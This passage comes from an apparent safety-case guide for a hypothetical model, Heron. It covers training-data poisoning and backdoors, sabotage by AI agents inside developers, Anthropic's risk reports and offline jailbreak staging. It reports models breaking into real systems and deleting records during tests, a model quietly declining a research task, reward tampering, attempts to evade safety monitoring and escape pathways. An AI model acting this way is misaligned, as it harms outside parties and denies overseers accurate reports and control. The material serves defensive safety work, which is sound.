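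The attack through a web page or tool is the most troubling for a safety case, because the attacker never touches the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the attack was just prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. The student models already obeyed the same instructions in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before the poisoned training, which greatly increased this weakness.

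Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, did not remove the backdoor either. After three rounds on clean τ-Bench tasks, the agent's success rate rose from about 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data more than 99% of the time when the trigger appeared. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that clean training weakens a backdoor. One possible reason is that the base-model experiment poisoned 25% or 50% of the original training examples. That is realistic for an attacker who builds the whole model, but it is weak evidence about a backdoor that someone inserted with a few hundred web pages. The agents were also fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A developer should not count later training as a safeguard until it has measured the effect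 on its own models.

### A model that trains its successor

AI companies increasingly use their models to write training data, so a misaligned model could try to pass hidden goals to the next one. Anthropic (2025) included this risk in its pilot sabotage report, and later reports call it "poisoning the training data of future models".

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) explains why the company sees a low risk of the model poisoning its successor's training data. To change the successor's goals, the model would have to supply enough poisoned data to have an effect while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of suspicious material small enough that nobody investigates. Anthropic has seen essentially no sign that the model has the goal of making a successor both misaligned and deceptive. When its researchers deliberately tried to create misaligned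 models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. However, they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

The argument became weaker between February and April. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lowered its rating of the model's lack of inclination from strong to moderate and its rating of data review from moderate to weak, so the pathway no longer has a strong mitigating factor. According to the April document, reviews are usually less strict for data that trains monitors, and filters do not catch tampering that happens after they have run. Anthropic thinks its monitoring of the model's work would be more likely to catch those attacks, so this part of the branch depends on a runtime control.

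Anthropic also argues that poisoning takes more data than one transcript can hold, so a single lapse by the model would not be enough. The 420,000 tokens in the study by Souly and colleagues would make a very long transcript, but a data pipeline might produce that much in minutes. The real obstacle is that many separate runs of the model would each have to decide to cheat. One run could get around this by changing the instructions or the code that the others use. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and relies on its other safeguards against sabotage to catch them. Whether one run could be enough matters because, in the pilot report, Anthropic said its evidence offered less reassurance about harm from one-off actions than about harm that requires long, reliable evasion.

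In February, Anthropic also argued that very subtle poisoning "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on clean data. Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data barely dilutes a backdoor casts some doubt on this, although they used blatant examples and Anthropic meant innocent-looking ones. The April account of the pathway omits the argument.

A successor that trains on large amounts of an older model's ordinary output often picks up the older model's traits, even if the older model did nothing wrong. Anthropic excludes this from the pathway and treats it as an ordinary alignment problem. That division is sensible as long as another branch covers the problem. In Heron's case, inherited misbehaviour would belong under Goal 2, and the training team should check that the people responsible for Goal 2 know this.

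Anthropic's August report covers poisoning by people as well, and rates the risk from all deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It argues that a capable backdoor is hard to plant without detection and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way. thezvi guesses that the rating is right but does not find it obvious. He objects that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse. For example, a fraudster might poison an agent so that it skips payment checks when it sees a certain phrase, and the agent might then skip other checks too. A safety case therefore cannot rule out poisoning just by arguing that nobody wants a catastrophe.

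### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They assumed that the attacker trains the whole model, which gives much more control than planting documents on the web.

If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that testers cannot detect just by sending inputs and reading the answers. Finding even one input on which the classifier differs from the version without the backdoor would take them an infeasible amount of time. Few people would dispute the assumption, since secure websites also depend on it.

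The other result is that, for certain simple kinds of model, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from testers who also have the weights and the training data. The proof for one such kind assumes, as cryptographers believe, that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. The result does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

Later work has extended the attack and found a partial defense. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) obtains similar results for neural networks whose owner has scrambled them with cryptographic methods. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method requires the correct answers to closely follow a simple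 mathematical pattern, such as a linear function of the input. That could suit some prediction tasks, but nobody knows of such a pattern for the open-ended text that Heron produces.

The theorem matters most for a base model from an untrusted source. If Heron's company had started from such a model, no amount of querying could establish that the model had no backdoor. The company would need evidence about who trained the model and how, or would have to train its own.

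### Evidence about the data

Heron's company can start by recording the *provenance* of each file, meaning where it came from, when the company collected it and who has changed it since. It can also store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Comparing the hashes just before training shows whether the files are the same ones the reviewers checked. This detects tampering after the filters have run, provided that the person who can alter the files cannot also alter the stored hashes.

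A record of where training data came from is not evidence that the data is harmless. In the attack through a web page or tool, an accurate record would list the developer's own teacher model as the source. The record is still useful if a source later turns out to be bad, because the developer can identify every model trained on it.

Checks on the contents have to detect very small numbers of poisoned documents. Suppose Heron's training set has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they read 100,000 documents chosen at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 12 million.

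Software can screen all the data, but it makes mistakes. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over their training data. On the web examples from a poisoned supplier, one guardrail flagged 3.2% of the poisoned examples and 0.6% of the clean ones. At the same rates, screening Heron's billion documents would flag about 8 poisoned documents and more than 6 million clean ones. Another guardrail flagged clean web examples more often than poisoned ones.

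The best result came from the web data that the teacher model had recorded, where the planted instructions were part of the text. One guardrail caught 69% of the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones, but more than 370 poisoned examples would still have remained. Supplier poisoning first had an effect at 225 examples and almost always worked at 454. None of the guardrails was made for this job, so a purpose-built screen might do better. Even so, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

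For a safety case, how often a filter detects poisoned data matters more than whether the developer has a filter. Anthropic says in its April update that its review of training environments found and fixed many problems but missed some, and that it has not quantified the review's effectiveness. A developer can measure the detection rate by hiding harmless marked examples in the data and counting how many the reviewers and filters catch.

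### Evidence about the finished model

A behavioural audit looks for hidden behaviour by questioning the model and giving it tasks. Backdoors are hard to find this way because the auditors have to come across the trigger or something close to it. NDTV quotes Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company expects backdoors from intentional poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". Anthropic also says that it has limited insight into how governments use its models, which makes it harder to test the models under realistic conditions and find backdoors that an adversary planted for government use.

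An audit is much better evidence if the developer has measured how often it works. Heron's company could train 20 copies of the model, give each a different backdoor, and mix them with clean copies. A separate team would audit all of them without knowing which have backdoors. If the team finds 18 of the 20 backdoors, the measured detection rate is 90%, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. The company also has to count how many clean copies the team wrongly flags as backdoored.

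Boisvert and colleagues tested a method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and flags tasks that activate the changes in unusual ways. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena tasks, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a task was malicious. Much of the problem was that the harmless tasks differed from the examples used to teach the method what was normal, so better examples might help.

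Anthropic expects progress from two other ways of looking inside a model. *Model diffing* compares the internals of two models to find what changed between them, and *training data attribution* traces a behaviour to the training examples that produced it. Both would be useful against poisoning, since the developer usually has an earlier model to compare with and the full training set to search. For now they are research directions, and Heron's company should not lower its risk estimate because of them until it has tested them on backdoors it planted itself.

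### What a clean audit licenses

Suppose the company believes, before the audit, that there is a probability p that Heron has a backdoor. The audit finds a backdoor with probability d if there is one, and never accuses a clean model. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that Heron still has a backdoor is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that a model has a backdoor is 5%, and the probability d that an audit would find the backdoor if it existed is 90%. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.5%. If d is actually 72%, the result is about 1.5%, and if d is 30%, it is about 3.6%. For a backdoor that the audit cannot detect, d is zero and the probability stays at 5%.

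The measured rate applies only to backdoors like the ones the company planted. If those made the model produce gibberish or leak passwords, a clean audit is very weak evidence against a backdoor that makes the model's code slightly worse for a single customer. An attacker who knows how the audit works will choose a backdoor it tends to miss. The value of p is also only an expert judgment, because nobody has a record of past poisonings to estimate it from.

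The company could therefore write Goal 4 like this:

```
Goal 4: From January to June 2027, the risk from poisoned training data
        stays within its share.
|
+- Goal 4.1: Heron trained only on files that had passed review.
|     Solution: file fingerprints, compared just before training
+- Goal 4.2: The review catches most poisoned data of the listed kinds.
|     Solution: results for marked examples hidden in the data
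+- Goal 4.3: Heron is unlikely to have a backdoor of the listed kinds.
|     Solution: blind audit, with 18 of 20 planted backdoors found
+- Goal 4.4: Backdoors of other kinds stay within the rest of the share.
      Undeveloped
```

A fair summary of Goal 4.3 is "The audit found no backdoors, and the same team found 18 of 20 that we planted". Neither "Heron has no backdoors" nor "Heron's training data was clean" is a fair summary, because an audit of the model can miss poisoning that took effect and cannot reveal poisoning that had no effect on the model. Goal 4.4 will probably stay undeveloped for some time. Until the company has evidence for it, the headline claim should cover only the kinds of backdoor on the list.

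## Sabotage before deployment

A company that has protected Heron's weights and reviewed its training data still depends on the people and software that built and tested the model. Any of them could tamper with the work before Heron reaches its users. Goal 5 of the safety case covers this sabotage but has no supporting argument yet. Sabotage can also corrupt the evidence for the other goals. If someone alters the red-team results, the argument about runtime controls will look as strong as before, but the controls may be much worse than the argument implies.

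### Who could tamper, and with what

The saboteur could be an employee, an intruder or an AI model used inside the company. Anthropic's risk reports mostly cover AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition included inadvertent damage. Anthropic's April update excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, but still includes harm that is a side effect of misaligned behaviour. A developer that uses the arguments in these reports needs separate evidence about employees and intruders.

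| What the saboteur damages | Example | Resulting error in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A change drops the examples that teach Heron to refuse | The finished model differs from the one the developers describe |
| Test results | A scoring script counts some successful attacks as blocked | The measured failure rate is too low |
| Safety research | An agent does careless work on a new way to find backdoors | The company trusts a method that does not work, or abandons one that does |
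| Monitors | Someone exempts a group of accounts from logging | A lack of alarms looks like good behaviour |

Suppose Heron's testers try 1,000 attacks and 20 get through, but an altered scoring script records 15 of those as blocked. The failure rate in the safety case is then 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. If outside reviewers rescore 100 randomly chosen answers, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one altered result, and with 200 answers the chance is about 97%. This check works only if the saboteur could not also change the recorded answers, so the company should store them where neither the testers nor their AI agents can edit them.

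Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models acting as agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The simulations are evidence that models can behave this way, but they do not show how often it happens in real work.

### Extending the boundary to the laboratory

Filters on Heron's public service have no effect on an agent that edits training code inside the company. Tests before release may also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that such tests suit cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer is using it. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

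Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep one of its most powerful models internal. A safety case limited to the public service would not cover that model. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely and first deployed it only in places with better controls. The drawback of such an early review is that most of the evidence comes from unfinished versions of the model.

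If the system boundary includes the laboratory, much of the sabotage risk can be treated as a gap in oversight, because the company can extend its monitors to the agents working there.

Changes that an engineer makes by hand remain a structural limit, as does tampering that finished before monitoring began. If a company starts monitoring its agents in March, no runtime control can stop a change that an agent made in January. That change was an oversight gap when the agent made it, but it is a structural limit for a safety case written in December, so the company needs other evidence about it.

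Heron's company could divide Goal 5 accordingly:

```
Goal 5: From January to June 2027, the risk from sabotage before
        deployment stays within its share.
|
+- Goal 5.1: Monitors cover the AI agents inside the company and block
|            their most harmful actions.
|     Solution: coverage figures, staged sabotage attempts
+- Goal 5.2: Nobody can change training code, tests or monitors alone.
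|     Solution: change history, access audit
+- Goal 5.3: The test results for Goals 2 to 4 are genuine.
|     Solution: outside team's repeat of a random sample
+- Goal 5.4: Tampering before monitoring began did not affect Heron.
      Undeveloped
```

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's work is the most detailed public attempt to argue something like Goal 5.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the evidence against each of its eight pathways to catastrophe. In this table, "Inclination" means evidence that the model is not disposed to pursue that pathway.

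| Pathway | How often the model must misbehave, and how complex the actions are | Inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does slightly poor safety research, over and over | High frequency, low complexity | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotages a few important pieces of safety research | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaves security holes in code for later models to use | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
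| Poisons the training data of its successors | Moderate frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Moderate |
| Copies itself out and keeps running | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Keeps an unmonitored copy of itself running inside the company | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotages research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
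| Sabotages decisions in major governments | High frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Weak |

The frequency and complexity ratings determine which evidence matters most. If a pathway requires the model to misbehave often, Anthropic would expect its tests to have shown signs of the necessary goals. If the pathway requires complex actions, the model's limited ability to plan in secret is reassuring. Neither argument helps much if the pathway requires only a simple, one-off act, so the case then depends more on monitoring and other defences specific to the pathway.

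For two of the pathways, research sabotage and security holes, Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because one discovery would prompt a search for the rest. If monitors catch 10% of attempts, independently of one another, a model that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, but a model that makes only two has a 19% chance. These figures also depend on the independence assumption, because a model that finds an unmonitored route can make all 20 attempts there without triggering an alarm.

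The detection rate also has to cover the whole process, including the steps after the first alarm. thezvi notes that a second filter at Anthropic cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the correct alarms.

Poor safety research is the hardest pathway to monitor. An agent can do careless work without planning to, so its written reasoning may contain nothing suspicious. In February, Anthropic relied partly on its researchers' frequent involvement. It estimated that deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. It expected this reassurance to weaken as agents took over more of the work.

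A mild case has since occurred. thezvi describes a controlled experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but quietly avoided inventing new ones, and nobody noticed until someone read the experiment's notebook three days later. thezvi thinks Claude had understandable reasons to decline and should have been free to do so openly. Declining silently damaged the research because the team could have mistaken the refusal for a failure to find anything.

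### The claims behind the August rating

By August 2026 Anthropic had reorganised its argument around eight claims, which thezvi lists and disputes one by one. In plainer words, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.
3. Severe misalignment that appears across many situations, but that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
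4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular situations also carries a low risk, though Anthropic is less confident about this.
5. Anthropic would probably limit the harm from known or situation-specific misalignment.
6. It is somewhat likely that Anthropic would limit the harm from unnoticed, widespread misalignment.
7. The eight pathways cover the risk well enough.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low.

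Most of the argument depends on the models being bad at hiding misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that if they were good at it, the lack of warning signs would no longer be evidence for several of the other claims. To show that they are bad at it, Anthropic cites their poor results on tests of secret reasoning and concealed action. thezvi agrees with the claim for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose.

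A mistake in Anthropic's training has made some of this evidence less reliable. The company reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it tries not to reward or punish that reasoning because doing so could teach a model to hide its thoughts. But the reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in an estimated 5.1% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and 2.7% of those for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview this way. The leak was unintentional, but deliberately causing one would be an effective way for a saboteur to weaken the safety case.

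thezvi has other objections. If widespread misalignment existed and nobody had noticed it, the company would be badly placed to limit the harm. The list of pathways is also a weak test of Anthropic's defences, because the company had those eight in mind when it built them, and the next problem may be a ninth. thezvi also rejects the earlier argument that a model's escape would do limited harm, at least for a model as capable as Model 2.

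A model might also behave well until it was confident that sabotage would succeed, because it understood that it would get only one chance. Anthropic conceded in April that good behaviour in deployment would not be sufficient evidence against this possibility. It considered such a strategy very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see clumsier attempts first. This argument is reasonable if progress is gradual, but Anthropic also describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as larger than the steps between earlier releases.

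*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raises its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It describes the change as precautionary, since Anthropic thinks its formal arguments probably still support "very low". thezvi is inclined to say "medium". Neither defines these words by a probability, so Heron's company could not use the rating to show that sabotage stays within a numerical share of its limit.

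### Three analyses of an internal coding agent

All these pathways start with something the model does. Carlucci and colleagues, in the study of an AI company's internal coding agents discussed earlier, looked instead at the people, procedures and software around the model. They applied three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to their reconstruction of a typical company.

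*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) treats a company's published safety policies as the design for a control system and looks for missing parts. It produced about 50 findings. The public documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail and name someone who can expand a deployment before an audit, but they name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict one. They also don't specify who writes the rules that the access controls enforce, so a saboteur might be able to loosen those rules gradually without anyone checking the overall effect. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without saying so.

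*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) examines who gives instructions to whom and how each instruction could become unsafe. In one example, the oversight team orders an agent shut down, but the order arrives after the agent has done the damage. The warning may have sat in a queue, or approval may have taken too long. A search for broken components would miss this failure because every component worked.

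The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) examines how ordinary work can wear controls down. It identified four patterns:

- **Drift.** Staff accumulate exceptions to the rules and remove alarms that have never caught anything. The same pressures weaken several controls together.
- **A new model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, but its monitors remain tuned to the old one.
- **Saturated code.** Agents write more and more of the tests and documentation, which then become the standard for judging agents' work.
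- **Persuasive explanations.** A reviewer reads the agent's account of a change along with the code, and ends up confirming the account when the job was to check the code.

The last two bear directly on Goal 5.3 because they let an agent influence the evidence about itself without breaking into anything. However, FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly. It can show how weak the defences might be when a saboteur arrives, but it does not model a saboteur who studies those defences.

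Using public information, Carlucci and colleagues could build a plausible picture of the company and find hazards, but they could not determine whether the hazards were real. Outsiders cannot tell whether rules are drifting, how strongly agents' explanations sway reviewers, or how long staff take to act on an alarm. For the same reason, Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their findings by likelihood or severity. They suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the full records to an auditor in confidence. Heron's company could finish the analysis itself using its own records.

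### Models under test that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found the three incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models got into real systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's fuller assessment describes what happened:

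| Model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
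| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

All four incidents occurred in exercises from the outside partner whose test environment was misconfigured. The models were told that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Anthropic had turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring for the tests, although the models kept their safety training. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It had been strengthening its security and its monitoring of internal agents since April, but that work had not covered evaluations.

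The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in late July, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. The institute counted 10 of 122 runs in which a model acted against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Mythos 5 took most of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

None of this was sabotage of the developer. Anthropic found that the Claude models in its four incidents were trying to complete their assigned exercises and neither hid their actions nor worked together. The tests also ran on computers with no access to the company's sensitive systems. The incidents still matter for Goal 5 because they tested whether monitors and audits would detect a model doing serious harm before release.

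Anthropic later checked which of its controls would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Its new live monitors also catch such behaviour reliably. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. A developer that relies on such monitors should add a second monitor that assesses the model's actions without seeing its explanation.

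Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on the models' explanations. In July it said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It then reran parts of the transcripts with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty environment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a similar pattern in the OpenAI case, where a model recognized a problem while reasoning but continued.

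### What the audits before release missed

Anthropic had seen and reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its audits still "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, so the behaviour was easy to find once Anthropic knew what to test.

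Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30% of runs. They acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Nobody can be sure what they would do in a real system. If an audit of Heron finds no problems, the company should report the situations the auditors tried alongside the result.

Faults in training can also cause the behaviour that an audit is supposed to find. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. In the spring of 2026, the company froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including cheating and broken instructions. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.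 A saboteur could slip a bad task past the same reviewers, so the company needs to know how often they make this mistake, whether the bad tasks are accidental or deliberate.

### The deleted jobs

The agents that deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive computer cluster at Anthropic were described earlier as an oversight gap. Anthropic believes the agents meant to delete only their own jobs, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cannot confirm this because nobody logged what they did. No later control can fix that problem. The new blocking controls apply to future agents, and the offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

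Heron's company would face the same difficulty under Goal 5.4 if it had trained or tested Heron on such a cluster. The deletion was obvious, but a small change to a scoring script would not have been, and a period without logs provides no evidence either way. The company could compare the code with a copy from before that period, rerun the affected tests on clean machines, and ask a different team to review the results. If it can't do this for some part of the training, it should record the period and its dates in the safety case as a residual risk.

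## Attacks developed offline

Goal 6 of the safety case covers attacks prepared on an attacker's own computer, where Heron's company can't inspect or stop the preparation. The company therefore has to base its argument on the moments when the attacker needs Heron, and on what happens when someone uses the finished attack.

ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems, belongs to MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, with ways to mitigate them. One of its 16 tactics, "AI Attack Staging", is tailoring an attack to a particular target. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it "difficult to mitigate".

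This statement is narrower than it may sound. Staging also includes poisoning the target model, which requires access to the target's data or systems. The difficulty concerns only preparation, since the attack itself may have to pass through a service the developer controls. Even preparation can leave traces. MITRE notes that attackers sometimes collect public material from the target's own servers, so the target learns something about who took it. For Heron's company this would be weak evidence, because thousands of ordinary customers download the same documentation.

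### Three cases

An attacker who wants to get past Heron's safeguards can practise on a similar model and approach Heron only when the attack is ready. This practice is a structural limit because Heron's safeguards can't act on it. However, the attacker will often appear on Heron's service before the real attack, because something that worked on the similar model may not work on Heron. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an exercise in which a red team prepared its inputs offline, tested them on the live service, and only then carried out the attack.

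**Building with an open model.** An attacker can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, and use it to develop the whole attack without the model's developer seeing any of it. This risk belongs in Heron's safety case in full if Heron's company published Heron's weights, but only as a point of comparison if the model came from another company.

An attacker can get useful answers from Heron and finish the project without it. The requests pass through the service, but their purpose may not be clear. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research.

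| Case | What the developer cannot see | What comes back into view |
|---|---|---|
| Practising on a stand-in | The practice | Trial runs and the attack itself, on the hosted service |
| Building with an open model | All of the work | The finished product, but only to its victims or to suppliers the attacker needs |
| Carrying work away | Everything after the last answer | The earlier requests, in the developer's logs; later the product, to its victims |

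Heron's company could divide Goal 6 to match:

```
Goal 6: From January to June 2027, the risk from attacks developed offline
        stays within its share.
|  Context: Heron's weights are not public.
|
+- Goal 6.1: The company notices a prepared attack soon after someone
|            first uses it on Heron.
|     Solution: tests by attackers who had time to prepare
|     Open defeater: "The testers had two weeks. Real attackers have months."
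+- Goal 6.2: The company responds before the attacker has what they need.
|     Solution: repair times for past jailbreaks
+- Goal 6.3: Work carried away from Heron adds little to what attackers
|            can already do with open models.
|     Solution: comparison with the best open model
+- Goal 6.4: Outside defences can absorb the attempts that remain.
      Undeveloped
```

### Noticing an attack and responding in time

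In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic made an argument about biological weapons much like Goals 6.1 and 6.2. It expected a weapons project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers along the way. The attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that works on many questions and keeps working. Anthropic had earlier estimated that publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. As of February, it knew of none since May 2025.

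This argument protects much better against long projects than short ones. If a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, a project that needs help on 30 separate days would take about 300 days, giving the company many chances to notice it. An attacker who needs only one session would wait about ten days. Anthropic concedes that someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further AI help. It thinks sustained help is far more likely to matter, but it is less confident in its safeguards if that is wrong.

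The evidence that Anthropic would notice a secret jailbreak is weaker. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 have taken part each month. They work through accounts that Anthropic can monitor, and they have a reason to report what they find. A real attacker who practises on a stand-in does so out of Anthropic's sight and has no such reason to report. The bounty therefore measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but gives little evidence of how soon the company would notice one that nobody reported. Anthropic had also given less priority to searching its logs for jailbreaks in use, because it had not found the results actionable enough.

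Heron's company could measure how long it takes to notice an unreported jailbreak by having a trusted team use one on the live service, at the low volume a careful attacker would choose. The company could also answer the open defeater by telling its testers how the safeguards work, to make up for their having two weeks rather than months. If the testers still fail to break the safeguards, the two-week limit is less of a worry.

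How fast the company has to respond depends on the attack. Anthropic admitted that the jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. A delay of a few weeks might be tolerable when the attacker needs months of help, but some cyberattacks take only hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, attackers used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing an account after a day would have been too late to help the victim in the first case, but it could have protected most of the organisations in the second.

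The same report covers misuse, from fraud to weapons development, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it if they had. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that other users sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons.

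These cases show that serious attackers use hosted models, and that some return often enough for the developer to catch them. They can't show how many attackers the developer missed. Someone who got one useful answer and left would be much less likely to appear in such a report than someone who ran a whole operation through the service. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That is some evidence that their safeguards deter attackers, but the record would look the same if attacks on these models had gone undetected.

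### Absolute and marginal risk

Goal 6.3 is a claim about *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds beyond what already exists without it. Anthropic's February report gives two ratings for each kind of catastrophe:

- Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems impose over and above the risk from other developers' systems.
- Absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

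Anthropic's definition of absolute risk is unusual. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) uses the term for the total amount of risk, whereas Anthropic uses it for the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. This is a useful test of a company's practices, but it could be far from the real total if other developers are much more or much less careful.

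A marginal figure also needs a baseline. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance, models from an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. "Heron adds little" may be true against only some of these, so Goal 6.3 has to name the open model and the date of the comparison.

The case for counting only marginal risk is strongest when the baseline is an open model. Suppose anyone can download a model as good as Heron at some dangerous task and remove its safeguards. A stricter filter on Heron would then stop hardly any attacks, because attackers would use the other model, while honest users would face more refusals. Outsiders can also check the comparison by running the open model themselves. If the baseline were a competitor's hosted model, the company would have to guess at safeguards it cannot see.

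Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced an earlier promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument concerns the whole industry and does not support a claim that Heron itself is safe.

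Williams and colleagues point out that matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged only if the risk does not grow with the number of users and the models are no more dangerous together than separately. The first condition fails for harms such as bad health advice. The second matters a great deal for work that attackers continue outside Heron, because an attacker could get the one difficult step from Heron and do everything else with an unguarded open model. Heron's company will miss this if it compares the two models separately, so it should compare what testers achieve with the open model alone and with both models.

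### How far open models trail

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The gap is now shorter. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months on general capability since January 2026, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

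The lag may be longer for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI found the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The estimate also depends on which closed model one treats as equivalent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* matches DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released five months earlier, or with others released eight or nine months earlier.

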